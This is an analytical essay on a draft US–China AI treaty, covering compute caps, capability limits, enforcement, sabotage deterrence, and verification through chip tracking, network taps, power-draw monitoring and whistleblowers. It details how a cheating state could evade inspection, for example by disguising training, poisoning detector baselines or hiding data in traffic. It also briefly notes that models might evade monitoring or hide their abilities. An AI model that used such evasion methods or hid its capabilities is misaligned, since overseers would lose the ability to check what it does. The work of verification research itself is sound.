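Article VIII restricts research on more efficient AI chips, on training spread across many sites, and on general methods that would make AI much more capable or reduce the computing power it needs. Research on narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation could continue. One precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment of its creation. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think enforcement is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

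The United States and China would at first be the only members of the Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, review training runs and propose new thresholds, but either country could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the technical body's director could tighten a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

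The draft acknowledges that the United States would give up its lead in AI. That might appeal to China, but it is hard to reconcile with Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins".

### How a compute cap loosens

Governments can hold capability still only by lowering a compute cap as fast as training methods improve:

cap after t years = first cap / rᵗ,

where r is the factor by which the computing power needed for a given capability falls each year. Scher and colleagues take r to be 3. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), put it at about 6.

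| Years after signing | Cap needed if r = 3 | Cap needed if r = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²² |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 4.6 × 10²¹ |

If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a cap that stayed at 10²⁴ operations for two years would permit a model that would originally have needed 3.6 × 10²⁵. A cap that fell fast enough to offset this progress would drop below 10²² in about two and a half years. It would then forbid some training runs that the draft does not even require to be reported.

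The limit on small clusters would weaken too. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, which makes cheating impractical. If training became six times more efficient each year, then two years later the same chips could train an equally capable model in about 20 days.

The ban on research is meant to prevent this. If it cut r from 6 to 1.5, the cap would have to fall only to 4.4 × 10²³ in two years. But a single discovery can undo years of restraint. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone reduced the computing power needed about sevenfold. AI systems that do research could also find such methods faster than people have.

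Training compute is now a poor guide to capability, as recent American models show. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. His colleague Sam McCandlish said these included models that advanced the state of the art, and that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ would miss some capable systems. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

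MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ is a hundredth of 10²⁶, so it would still stop most leading developers today. But if the cap stayed fixed and progress were sixfold a year, developers could match a 10²⁶ model from 2026 by the middle of 2029 without exceeding the cap.

LawAI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using a threshold only to identify models for closer scrutiny, and updating it as methods improve. Updates would be difficult under MIRI's draft because both governments must agree to them. The country with better methods benefits while the cap stays unchanged, so it has a reason to veto updates.

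### Limits on measured capability

Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using pretraining loss, or the closely related perplexity, which developers can track during training. Both measure how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

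According to OpenAI figures in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. Pachocki expects more abilities to appear at around 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be.

The weakness of this measure is that it covers only the first stage of training. In the second, reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for solving problems, which can make it far more capable without changing its loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to it as the basis for a limit. His comparison of loss with an index of test scores, as IT之家 reports it, shows why:

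| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher.

Developers could also cheat on a limit on pre-training perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a model trained never to write the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick, but they might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues still support the limit as a first standard that developers could improve.

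For now, a loss limit would probably bind only American companies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, linked the limit to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six American technology companies signed on 29 September. No Chinese company signed it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*.

Kaplan would instead test finished models. He favours combining benchmark scores, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors based inside companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next one. A treaty could also cap the rate of progress, measured in benchmark points. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capability index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Governments could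 agree to return to the earlier pace.

Test scores can reveal abilities that loss doesn't, but they come only after the model exists and someone could steal it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A treaty needs an upper bound, meaning good evidence that a model can't do something dangerous, and a test provides none if the model answers every question correctly. The essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* suggests testing models on problems that nobody has solved. These tests would be harder, but a model that failed them could still be hiding its abilities.

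A compute cap and capability tests work better together. The cap can stop the largest projects before they begin, and tests can show when improved methods have made the cap too high.

### From consultation to force

The mildest response to a suspected breach is to ask the country about it, and Article XI of MIRI's draft gives the country five days to answer. Five days is suitable for an unregistered cluster or a late report, but slow for a deliberate attempt to break out of the treaty's limits. Under the draft's assumptions about chip speed, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days.

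The next step is to match the other side's acceleration. AI Futures Project proposes that the United States relax its limits if China speeds up and tighten them if China tightens its own. The threat is believable because a country does better by racing if its rival is racing. But carrying it out would start the race the treaty was meant to prevent, which would harm both countries.

The United States may not need to respond at the first sign of cheating. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not copy American companies' models or adopt their proven ideas. If so, an American slowdown would also slow China, and Washington would have some time to find out what had happened.

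Each country would have less time to respond to a breach if both had better training methods in reserve. Larsen and colleagues warn that if only training were limited, companies could keep discovering better algorithms, and a company that later broke the limit could catch up very quickly. Anthropic's recent pause is a small example. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next flagship model from November 2026 to January 2027, but smaller research projects continued and will make up part of the delay.

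Under the draft, the Executive Council could demand extra monitoring, make a country surrender AI hardware, or call for sanctions. But the council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. Each also has a veto in the UN Security Council, to which the draft allows appeals. The collective penalties would therefore work mainly against smaller countries. In a dispute with each other, the two powers would have to rely on what each could do alone, such as withholding chips or rare earths. In the example, if a halt needs a penalty of 2.2 to hold when detection is certain, it needs a penalty of 4.4 when the chance of detection is 50%, which is more than ordinary AI is worth to either country.

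The most severe response is in Article XII, which allows cyber or military action against facilities developing superintelligence. A country must first exhaust other means, except in an emergency. It must explain its action publicly, limit the harm to others and stop when the forbidden activity stops. The council then reviews whether the attack was necessary and proportionate. Consolidating chips would make such attacks easier, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, because each country would have registered the location of its clusters with a body that the other helps to run. This makes the threat of attack more effective, but it also gives countries a strong reason not to sign.

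### Sabotage without a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a kind of restraint that needs no agreement, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It argues that a country bidding for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and that fear of sabotage can hold every country back, as fear of nuclear retaliation does. A rival might start by spying, then secretly damage a training run, and bomb data centres only if everything else failed.

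MIRI's draft also allows force as a last resort, but it sets a numerical threshold for what is forbidden and gives a country that stays below it some assurance that nobody will attack. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme, each government decides for itself when a rival's project has become intolerable. It could mistake an ordinary commercial data centre for a bid for superintelligence and attack it, or fail to recognise a real bid until too late.

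Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND doubted the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A country can see a nuclear attack, but it would have to guess how close its rival was to superintelligence, and it could not be sure that sabotage would stop the project. David Abecassis, who co-wrote MIRI's draft, argued that deterrence by threat of sabotage needs earlier and clearer red lines.

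A threat to bomb a nuclear power's data centres is also believable only if the government making it thinks losing the race would be almost as bad as war. In the RAND model, such a government is also the most tempted to race, so threats of sabotage are most credible when governments are least willing to restrain themselves. If China came to see second place as tolerable, it would have less reason to attack and more reason to accept a treaty.

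Threats may still play a secondary role. Covert sabotage takes fewer resources than war and is easier to deny, and the possibility of it could make both governments more willing to negotiate. But a cyberattack that delayed a training run by a month would do little to reduce a six-month lead, and it might persuade the victim to move its work somewhere harder to reach.

### Countries outside the agreement

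Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped development, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Their draft treaty would therefore deny countries that don't join any AI chips and chip factories that could, without supervision, lead to superintelligence. Members would get access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

This pressure could work because so few companies make advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that TSMC needs. China would not accept Taiwan's signature as a state, so Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's position under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party to that treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors through an arrangement with the United States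 and the IAEA.

Other countries might resent rules that two powers wrote and can veto. A related draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the same compute thresholds but would create an international agency with a 15-member council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no veto, and most decisions would need only a majority. The agency would generally keep what it learned about a training run confidential, whereas under MIRI's later version Washington and Beijing would receive that information.

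The broader version is closer to China's wish for the United Nations to lead, but the United States could lose a vote on its own companies. Trump would surely call that "globalist regulation". The two-power version protects both countries from being outvoted, but it gives other countries less reason to join.

### Sudden withdrawal

Article XV of MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal. During that year, the council and the technical body may take steps to ensure that the departing country can't later build superintelligence, and the country must cooperate. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal from that treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

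A year's notice helps if a government leaves because of a change in policy or a trade dispute, but much less if it leaves to race for advanced AI. Such a government would have little reason to hand over its chips, and a few large data centres could finish a major training run long before the notice expired.

Destroying the chips would solve much of this problem, since a country might then need a decade or more to replace them. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, and they rely on inspections and the threat of enforcement to make up for the shorter warning. A compromise would be to keep only as many chips as permitted uses require and to limit the speed of the connections between them, since large training runs depend on fast connections.

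## How each side could check the other

A treaty that leaves AI chips running protects the two countries only if each can check what the other's chips are doing. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe how inspectors might do this. They consider only projects that use thousands of high-end chips for months. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI report, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume that a well-funded government is trying to cheat. They conclude that most verification methods need years of development, but that inspectors with enough access to buildings could often work without the missing technology.

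### From a declaration to a finding

Checking begins when each country declares its large AI data centres and what it uses them for. In Baker and colleagues' scheme, inspectors then have to answer four questions:

1. Did the declared work happen as described?
2. Did it obey the rules?
3. Did the declared data centres also do something else?
4. Does the country have large clusters that it did not declare?

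A country that cheats will choose the kind of violation inspectors are least likely to notice. Suppose inspectors have a 95% chance of catching forbidden work at a declared site but only a 20% chance of finding a secret one. The country would then build a secret site, so the whole system would have only a 20% chance of catching it. The IAEA had this problem in Iraq in the late 1980s, when it relied on routine inspections of individual facilities and missed a secret nuclear weapons programme.

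Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checking. Each could in principle be used alone to answer all four questions, so a country would have to evade several at once to cheat undetected.

| Layer | What it shows | How a country could fool it | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | The code, data and model that each chip used | Exploit a flaw in the chip or steal its secret key | On sale, but probably not secure enough |
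| Network taps | Data passing between chips or leaving the building | Hide messages in ordinary traffic | Designs |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the chips' activity matches the declared work | Disguise forbidden work as permitted work | Tests on single chips |
| Whistleblowers | What employees know | Use a small, loyal, closely watched team | Ready to use |
| Interviews | Gaps and contradictions in employees' accounts | Rehearse a false story | Ready to use |
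| National intelligence | Secret sites, purchases and messages | Counter-intelligence | Ready to use |

### Counting the chips and locating them

Inspectors could track new chips from the factory because few companies make them. Only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and TSMC dominates the final step, packaging the memory and processor together. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret buildings, since developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many sites.

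Chips already sold are harder to track. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's estimate that companies have made 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them, but has matched only 15% of the total to particular large data centres. It attributes about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China without naming an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of the 4.5 million and leave around a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for ten clusters of 100,000 chips, and smuggled chips are likely to be among the last found.

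The simplest way to confirm a declared stock is to visit and read the serial numbers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't be continuous. Inspection can also fail. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that the alleged scheme replaced machines that had already gone to China with dummy servers bearing copied labels and serial numbers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the machines work and that the people showing them round are who they say they are.

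Video inspections cost less, but a country could fake the feed with AI. An inspector can make this harder by giving staff unexpected instructions, such as to open a particular rack or hold up a code.

Another method is to pick serial numbers at random and ask the owner to hand over those chips within 24 to 48 hours. If 10% of a declared stock is missing, 30 requests have a 96% chance of including at least one missing chip. The burden on the owner would be small, because one American computing centre already replaces about 0.45% of its chips each year due to faults. Avellar and Grunewald suggest American embassies as the collection points. A treaty between equals would probably need a neutral office instead, because neither country would want to leave its best chips with the other's diplomats.

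A chip's response time can also help prove where it is. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded message, and the chip replies using a secret key that only it holds. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond must be within 100 kilometres. An operator can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply. Making it seem nearer is harder, but an unusually fast private line can do it if the system assumes ordinary internet speeds. A thief who extracts the key can have another machine reply instead.

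Researchers have built a basic location check for Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported chips. These checks can't locate a chip in a warehouse or one disconnected from the internet, but inspectors would have a reason to visit if a chip stopped responding.

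### Chips that report on themselves

Inspectors can learn little about what a chip does from its location. The most detailed evidence could come from the chip itself. A feature called secure boot allows a chip to start only with approved system software, which could keep a signed record of every model, dataset and program the chip runs. Confidential computing, a related feature, lets two parties combine secret information for one agreed purpose. Inspectors could use it to test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the test questions.

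Nvidia, Huawei and Google have all built or announced versions of confidential computing. Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions would withstand an attack by a government. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module, and Intel reports that researchers found 55 flaws in its own and AMD's security technologies in 2024. Manufacturers often can't repair such flaws once a chip has left the factory. Replacing 4 million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre chips Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost about $120 billion.

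Using chips to verify a treaty is harder because the United States and China distrust each other's manufacturers. China would have to trust that an American chip reports only what the treaty allows, and the United States would have to trust that a Huawei chip reports everything it should. Either government could order a hidden change to its country's chips at the design stage or in the factory.

Chips could also be designed to stop working without regular permission, which would make a secret data centre useless within weeks or months. But if a country's rival grants that permission, the rival can also switch off the country's AI. Baker and colleagues describe a milder version in which a country licenses its own chips and the other side can see every licence but cannot block it.

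### Taps on the network

Separate devices avoid some of this distrust, because each country can help design them and take samples apart. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a device that would sit on every data cable between an AI data centre and the outside world. It works in four steps:

1. The device computes a hash of everything that passes. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if the data change but doesn't reveal them.
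2. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator must keep the data.
3. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the operator supplies the matching data to a secure facility.
4. The facility repeats the computation to see whether the declared model really produced that output.

If an operator has falsified one record in a thousand, checking 3,200 records at random gives a 96% chance of catching at least one false record, however much data the site handles.

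An operator could still try to smuggle out results by varying the timing of messages or hiding data in unused header fields. The device therefore resets the timing and overwrites those fields with random numbers that the two sides generate together. A passive optical splitter gives the operator a copy of whatever goes to the inspectors, so the operator can confirm that only hashes leave. With this design, neither country has to trust a processor that the other controls.

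Cankaya and colleagues have designed this device but not built it. They think a small team of engineers could produce a demonstration version in a few months. Even a perfect device would only keep the results of forbidden work from leaving through the cables, and the work itself could continue. Someone must also guard the building, or an employee could carry a model out on a disk.

Taps between the chips inside a data centre would reveal more, because a training run constantly sends data from one chip to another. The strongest version would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware that connects the chips.

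### Repeating a sample of the work

A developer normally saves copies of a model as training proceeds. Inspectors can choose two successive copies and repeat the declared training from the earlier one to see whether they get the later one. Repeating 1% of a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 10²⁴ operations, so checking even a small part of one of the largest runs requires a substantial computer.

The results will not match exactly, because chips round numbers in slightly different ways, and a developer might exploit the difference to cheat. It might also invent a plausible series of copies without doing the training. Researchers have proposed further tests to catch this, but Baker and colleagues still list it as an open problem.

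To show that the chips did only the declared work, inspectors have to account for nearly all of the chips' time, because repeating that work can't rule out other uses. The unexplained share has to shrink as the site grows. At a site with 10,000 chips, an unexplained 10% amounts to 1,000 chips, which could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations, the cap in MIRI's draft treaty, in about a month. At a site with 100,000 chips, an unexplained 1% is enough for the same run.

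### What a power meter can reveal

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that a total electricity reading is weak evidence for this accounting, even though every operation consumes energy. On an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, permitted work in a common 16-bit number format used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, depending mainly on the data. Hidden work in a simpler 8-bit format could use as little as 0.51 picojoules. An operator can therefore declare ordinary work, run it with as little energy as possible, and use the energy saved for hidden work.

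The most hidden work that the energy reading allows, as a fraction of the chip's normal capacity, is

h × (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51 + 0.26,

where h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses and 0.26 allows for uncertainty about the chip's idle power. The chip must also have enough time left for the hidden work. The worst case comes at h = 0.42, when the formula gives 1.16. The result can exceed 1 because the chip does twice as many 8-bit operations per second. This is an upper limit that assumes everything favours the cheat at once, but in an actual test Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 0.41 of capacity.

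The limit falls to 0.34 if inspectors repeat the declared work and know the chip's clock speed. Without the clock speed it stays near 1, and no method of learning that speed is ready. The limit falls further, to 0.059, if inspectors can also assume that the hidden work resembles a realistic language model and that the chip never cools down. If that figure held for a site with 10,000 chips, the hidden work could still equal the output of 590 chips, enough to reach 10²⁴ operations in under two months.

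Inspectors can learn more from the pattern of power use than from the total. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor round the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They trained software on 930 recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of computing. It then distinguished model training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. Model training is recognisable mostly because power drops briefly whenever the chip updates the model.

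Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. The software caught three of them at least 99% of the time, although it had not seen each disguise before. The fourth, which changed only a small part of the model and mixed those changes with ordinary use, reduced detection to between 48% and 88%, depending on the model. Detection returned to at least 98% when the researchers added a rule to detect the brief drop in power. An earlier test, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), used the chip's own counters and caught a similar disguise only 43% of the time. Because the operator's software reports those counters, a cheating operator could also falsify them.

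In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) took the opposite approach, using a detector that learned only what the declared work looked like and raised an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within ordinary use, half of them within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The test used a very small model and did not include the disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp had found hardest to detect.

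The detector's weak point is the recording that defines normal activity. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the detector missed all the training in the best-hidden test run, with no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording and regularly run hidden training of their own to check that the alarm still works.

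Each of these experiments monitored one chip at a time, but a frontier data centre has 100,000 or more. If each of 100,000 chips produced one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 270,000 a day. The true rate could be much lower or higher, since Kimpson's test produced only one false alarm, but inspectors would need some automatic way to sort the alarms.

### Which secret sites could stay hidden

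All these methods assume that inspectors know where the chips are. How easily a country can hide a training run depends on how many chips it uses and for how long. An H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so a run takes

days = operations / (chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400).

Every 1,000 chips draw about one megawatt.

| Operations | Chips | Time | Power | Could a country hide it? |
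|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 100 | 289 days | 0.1 MW | Easily; the equipment fits in a 12-metre container |
| 10²⁴ | 1,000 | 29 days | 1 MW | Probably; its cooling looks like a hotel's or hospital's |
| 10²⁶ | 10,000 | 289 days | 10 MW | Only with deliberate concealment |
| 10²⁶ | 100,000 | 29 days | 100 MW | With great difficulty |

MIRI's draft treaty assumes that chips run close to their theoretical maximum speed, which would cut 29 days to about 12.

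Governments could search for such sites with their own satellites, signals interception and other remote sensors, known in arms control treaties as national technical means. The main visible clue is the cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that searched satellite images for data centres. It found every one in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts and missed all four that used less. A 10-megawatt site needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look odd on a building of about 2,000 square metres. A one-megawatt site has the same cooling equipment as many office buildings.

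Electricity records are also limited as a way to find data centres. A steady load of 10 megawatts is noticeable, but it could come from a factory, university or cryptocurrency mine. Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres worldwide use more than one megawatt, too many to inspect quickly. Inspectors would also have to get the records from the suspected country's own utilities.

These limits apply to sites that nobody has tried to disguise. Koopmanschap and Barten think a government that tried hard to hide its chips might conceal 10,000 or more, and they don't completely rule out 100,000. It could build underground or inside a factory that already uses a lot of power. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers data centers on the seabed, though it is unclear whether anyone could build them at the scale that frontier training needs. Few companies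 have experience building underwater, so hiring one would create witnesses.

By this estimate, MIRI's draft cap of 10²⁴ operations forbids training runs that satellites probably can't find. Enforcement would therefore depend almost entirely on tracking chips and on people disclosing what they know. A cap of 10²⁶ would be far easier to enforce but would allow much more capable models. Detection also gets harder as training becomes more efficient, because a smaller, less visible cluster can then produce the same model.

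### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies

A secret project needs people as well as chips. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the papers on three well-known models. OpenAI listed 287 for GPT-4, Meta 529 for Llama 3 and Google 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably leave out many people who would notice a violation, such as the staff who built the data centres.

The chance that a violation is exposed depends heavily on how many people know about it. If each person has a 0.5% chance of reporting it, a project with 300 people has a 78% chance of exposure, while one with 20 has about a 10% chance. A country that cheats would therefore keep the team small and watch it closely. AI that can do most of the research would make it easier to manage with a small team.

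Governments can encourage whistleblowing. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points to the American financial regulator's programme, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. For AI, he suggests anonymous reporting channels and asylum for a whistleblower's whole family. Baker and colleagues propose regular meetings between employees and inspectors, so that asking for one would not make anyone a suspect.

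In an interview, an employee may reveal something by accident, but interviewers have no reliable way to detect a practised liar. American intelligence agencies use polygraphs, but scientists have not shown that they work well for screening. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors question staff at the sites they visit. It also lets a member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, which that member cannot refuse, but no country has ever used this power.

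Intelligence agencies can look for hidden projects without the other side's permission. They might notice a run of chip purchases through front companies, or several well-known researchers who suddenly stop publishing. But a government that learns of a violation from a spy or an intercepted message may be unable to publish the evidence without losing the source. Other countries then have only its word, which will be hard to accept from the accused country's main rival.

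### How much detection is enough

Inspectors do not have to catch every violation. In the RAND model, racing alone brings a gain of G and a shared cost of c. Suppose that the rival discovers the breach in time with probability d. The cheat then loses its expected gain and pays a penalty Z. Compliance pays when

(1 − d)G ≤ c + dZ,

which means that d must be at least (G − c)/(G + Z).

G = 1.2 and c = 0.2 describe a government that worries little about losing control of AI. For it to comply, d must reach 0.83 without a penalty, but only 0.31 with a penalty of 2. A more worried government, with c = 1, would comply at d = 0.17 even without a penalty.

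The condition assumes that the danger to both countries remains even if the rival detects the breach. The result changes if detection achieves more or less than assumed.

| Effect of catching the breach | Detection needed if Z = 0 | Detection needed if Z = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The cheat loses its gain, but the shared danger remains | 0.83 | 0.31 |
| The cheat loses its gain, and the shared danger ends | 1 | 0.33 |
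| The cheat keeps its gain, and the shared danger remains | Never enough | 0.5 |

In most cases, therefore, a penalty helps more than better detection. With a credible penalty, mediocre detection methods can be useful in combination. Three independent methods that each have a 15% chance of catching a breach have a 39% chance together, which is enough when Z is 2. In practice the methods would not be fully independent, because a project with only 20 loyal employees, for example, is harder to detect through whistleblower programmes, interviews or spies.

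Timing may be the hardest part of the condition to satisfy. A run on 100,000 chips takes a month, so a report that arrives a year later gives the rival grounds to complain but no chance to stop the run. Sensors can raise an alarm within seconds, but they only monitor known chips. The methods most likely to reveal a secret site, such as spying and whistleblowing, are also the slowest and least predictable.

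### Protecting model weights and military secrets

The most obvious secret an inspection could expose is the weights of a leading model. A model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes at two bytes per weight, while inspectors may need only a yes-or-no answer. Most proposals try to give inspectors that answer without revealing anything else.

The two countries could check each other at a shared computing centre that neither controls alone. The inspecting country would supply the computers, guard them and run the tests, so it would know that nobody had tampered with the result. The inspected country would control the room around them, search people as they leave, block radio signals and limit how much data can go out. Nobody has built such a centre for this purpose. On a smaller scale, the UK AI Security Institute has used confidential computing to test AI safety privately with Anthropic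 and OpenMined, a non-profit group.

Military work is harder to check, because no army will let a rival repeat its classified computations, however secure the room. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the speed of the connections between groups of chips, which doesn't require inspectors to see any code. A group might contain 128 chips with fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside. The chips could still run a model that answers questions, since text takes up little data. But they could not easily join a large training run, because chips in different groups would have to exchange corrections to the whole model many times an hour.

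Inspectors would only have to check the cables and make sure nobody had added new ones. This could probably work with small changes to existing equipment. But researchers keep finding ways to train models with less communication, so a limit that works today may be too loose in a few years.

Inspected countries also fear that a sensor or tap might contain a hidden transmitter, or a switch that shuts down the data centre in a crisis. Baker and colleagues recommend simple devices with published designs, and would let both sides examine and take apart randomly chosen ones. This is realistic for a power meter but much less so for an advanced processor. According to a survey that Cankaya and colleagues cite, no single technique can prove that a capable enemy has not altered a complex chip.

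### Research and small runs

None of these methods works well for monitoring research on better algorithms, which MIRI's draft would restrict. Scher cites a study that found developers needed fewer than eight H100s to create about half of the technical advances behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size.

However, many ideas that succeed on a few chips fail in a large model, so a secret group would need a larger and more visible cluster to find out which ones work. Scher also expects that criminalizing the research would cut it to between 1% and 10% of its former level, though he calls this figure speculative.

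The 28 methods he lists for checking a research ban work best on organisations that inspectors already know about. An AI system could read a company's code and report only suspected violations. Inspectors could work permanently inside the leading laboratories, as American nuclear regulators have done at every power plant since 1978. But an AI that does research would be much harder to monitor than a human scientist, because a secret project can copy it, and it cannot flee with its family and seek asylum as a scientist could.

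Small training runs could also combine into a large one. Ten containers with 100 chips each could complete 10²⁴ operations in 29 days if they could share their results over ordinary internet connections without losing much speed. Satellite images would not reveal the containers, and each would use no more electricity than a mid-sized business. Inspectors could prevent this only if they knew where nearly all the chips were, and around a million may be uncounted before any treaty begins.

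## Obstacles from differing political systems and values

Inspectors would work under two very different political systems. In the United States, AI laboratories are private companies that can sue the government, the press is free, and elections are contested. In China, the Communist Party controls the courts and the press and can give orders to any company. Some critics of an AI agreement think China would use this difference to cheat. Others doubt that either government can keep a promise for decades, or that the two governments mean the same thing by "safety". Many Chinese strategists suspect that any limit a stronger rival proposes will serve to keep China weak.

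### Whether China would keep its word

In an article for the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg argue that an AI treaty would restrain only American companies, because the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not obey it. They put the likelihood that a treaty would limit advanced AI work in autocracies at "essentially zero", and compare China with the Soviet Union and with Germany after the Treaty of Versailles.

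The German case is a poor example of how autocracies behave, because Germany was a democracy in the 1920s, when its army secretly trained pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union. Many Germans also resented the arms limits, which their enemies had imposed after the First World War. The Soviet Union has a mixed record, since it hid a huge biological weapons programme but destroyed its intermediate-range missiles under inspection.

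Research on regime type is also inconclusive. Brett Ashley Leeds found in 2003 that non-democracies were more likely than democracies to break alliance promises in wartime, but that great powers were also more likely to break them than weaker states. In 2004, Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch found that democracies were less likely to come to an ally's aid. Beth Simmons studied compliance with the International Monetary Fund's currency rules and found that respect for law at home predicted compliance but democracy as such did not, which counts against China. But these studies concern allies and currencies, so they are a weak guide to how rivals treat limits on their own power. Governments also tend to sign agreements they would have kept anyway, which makes all of them look more reliable than they would be under a costly limit on AI.

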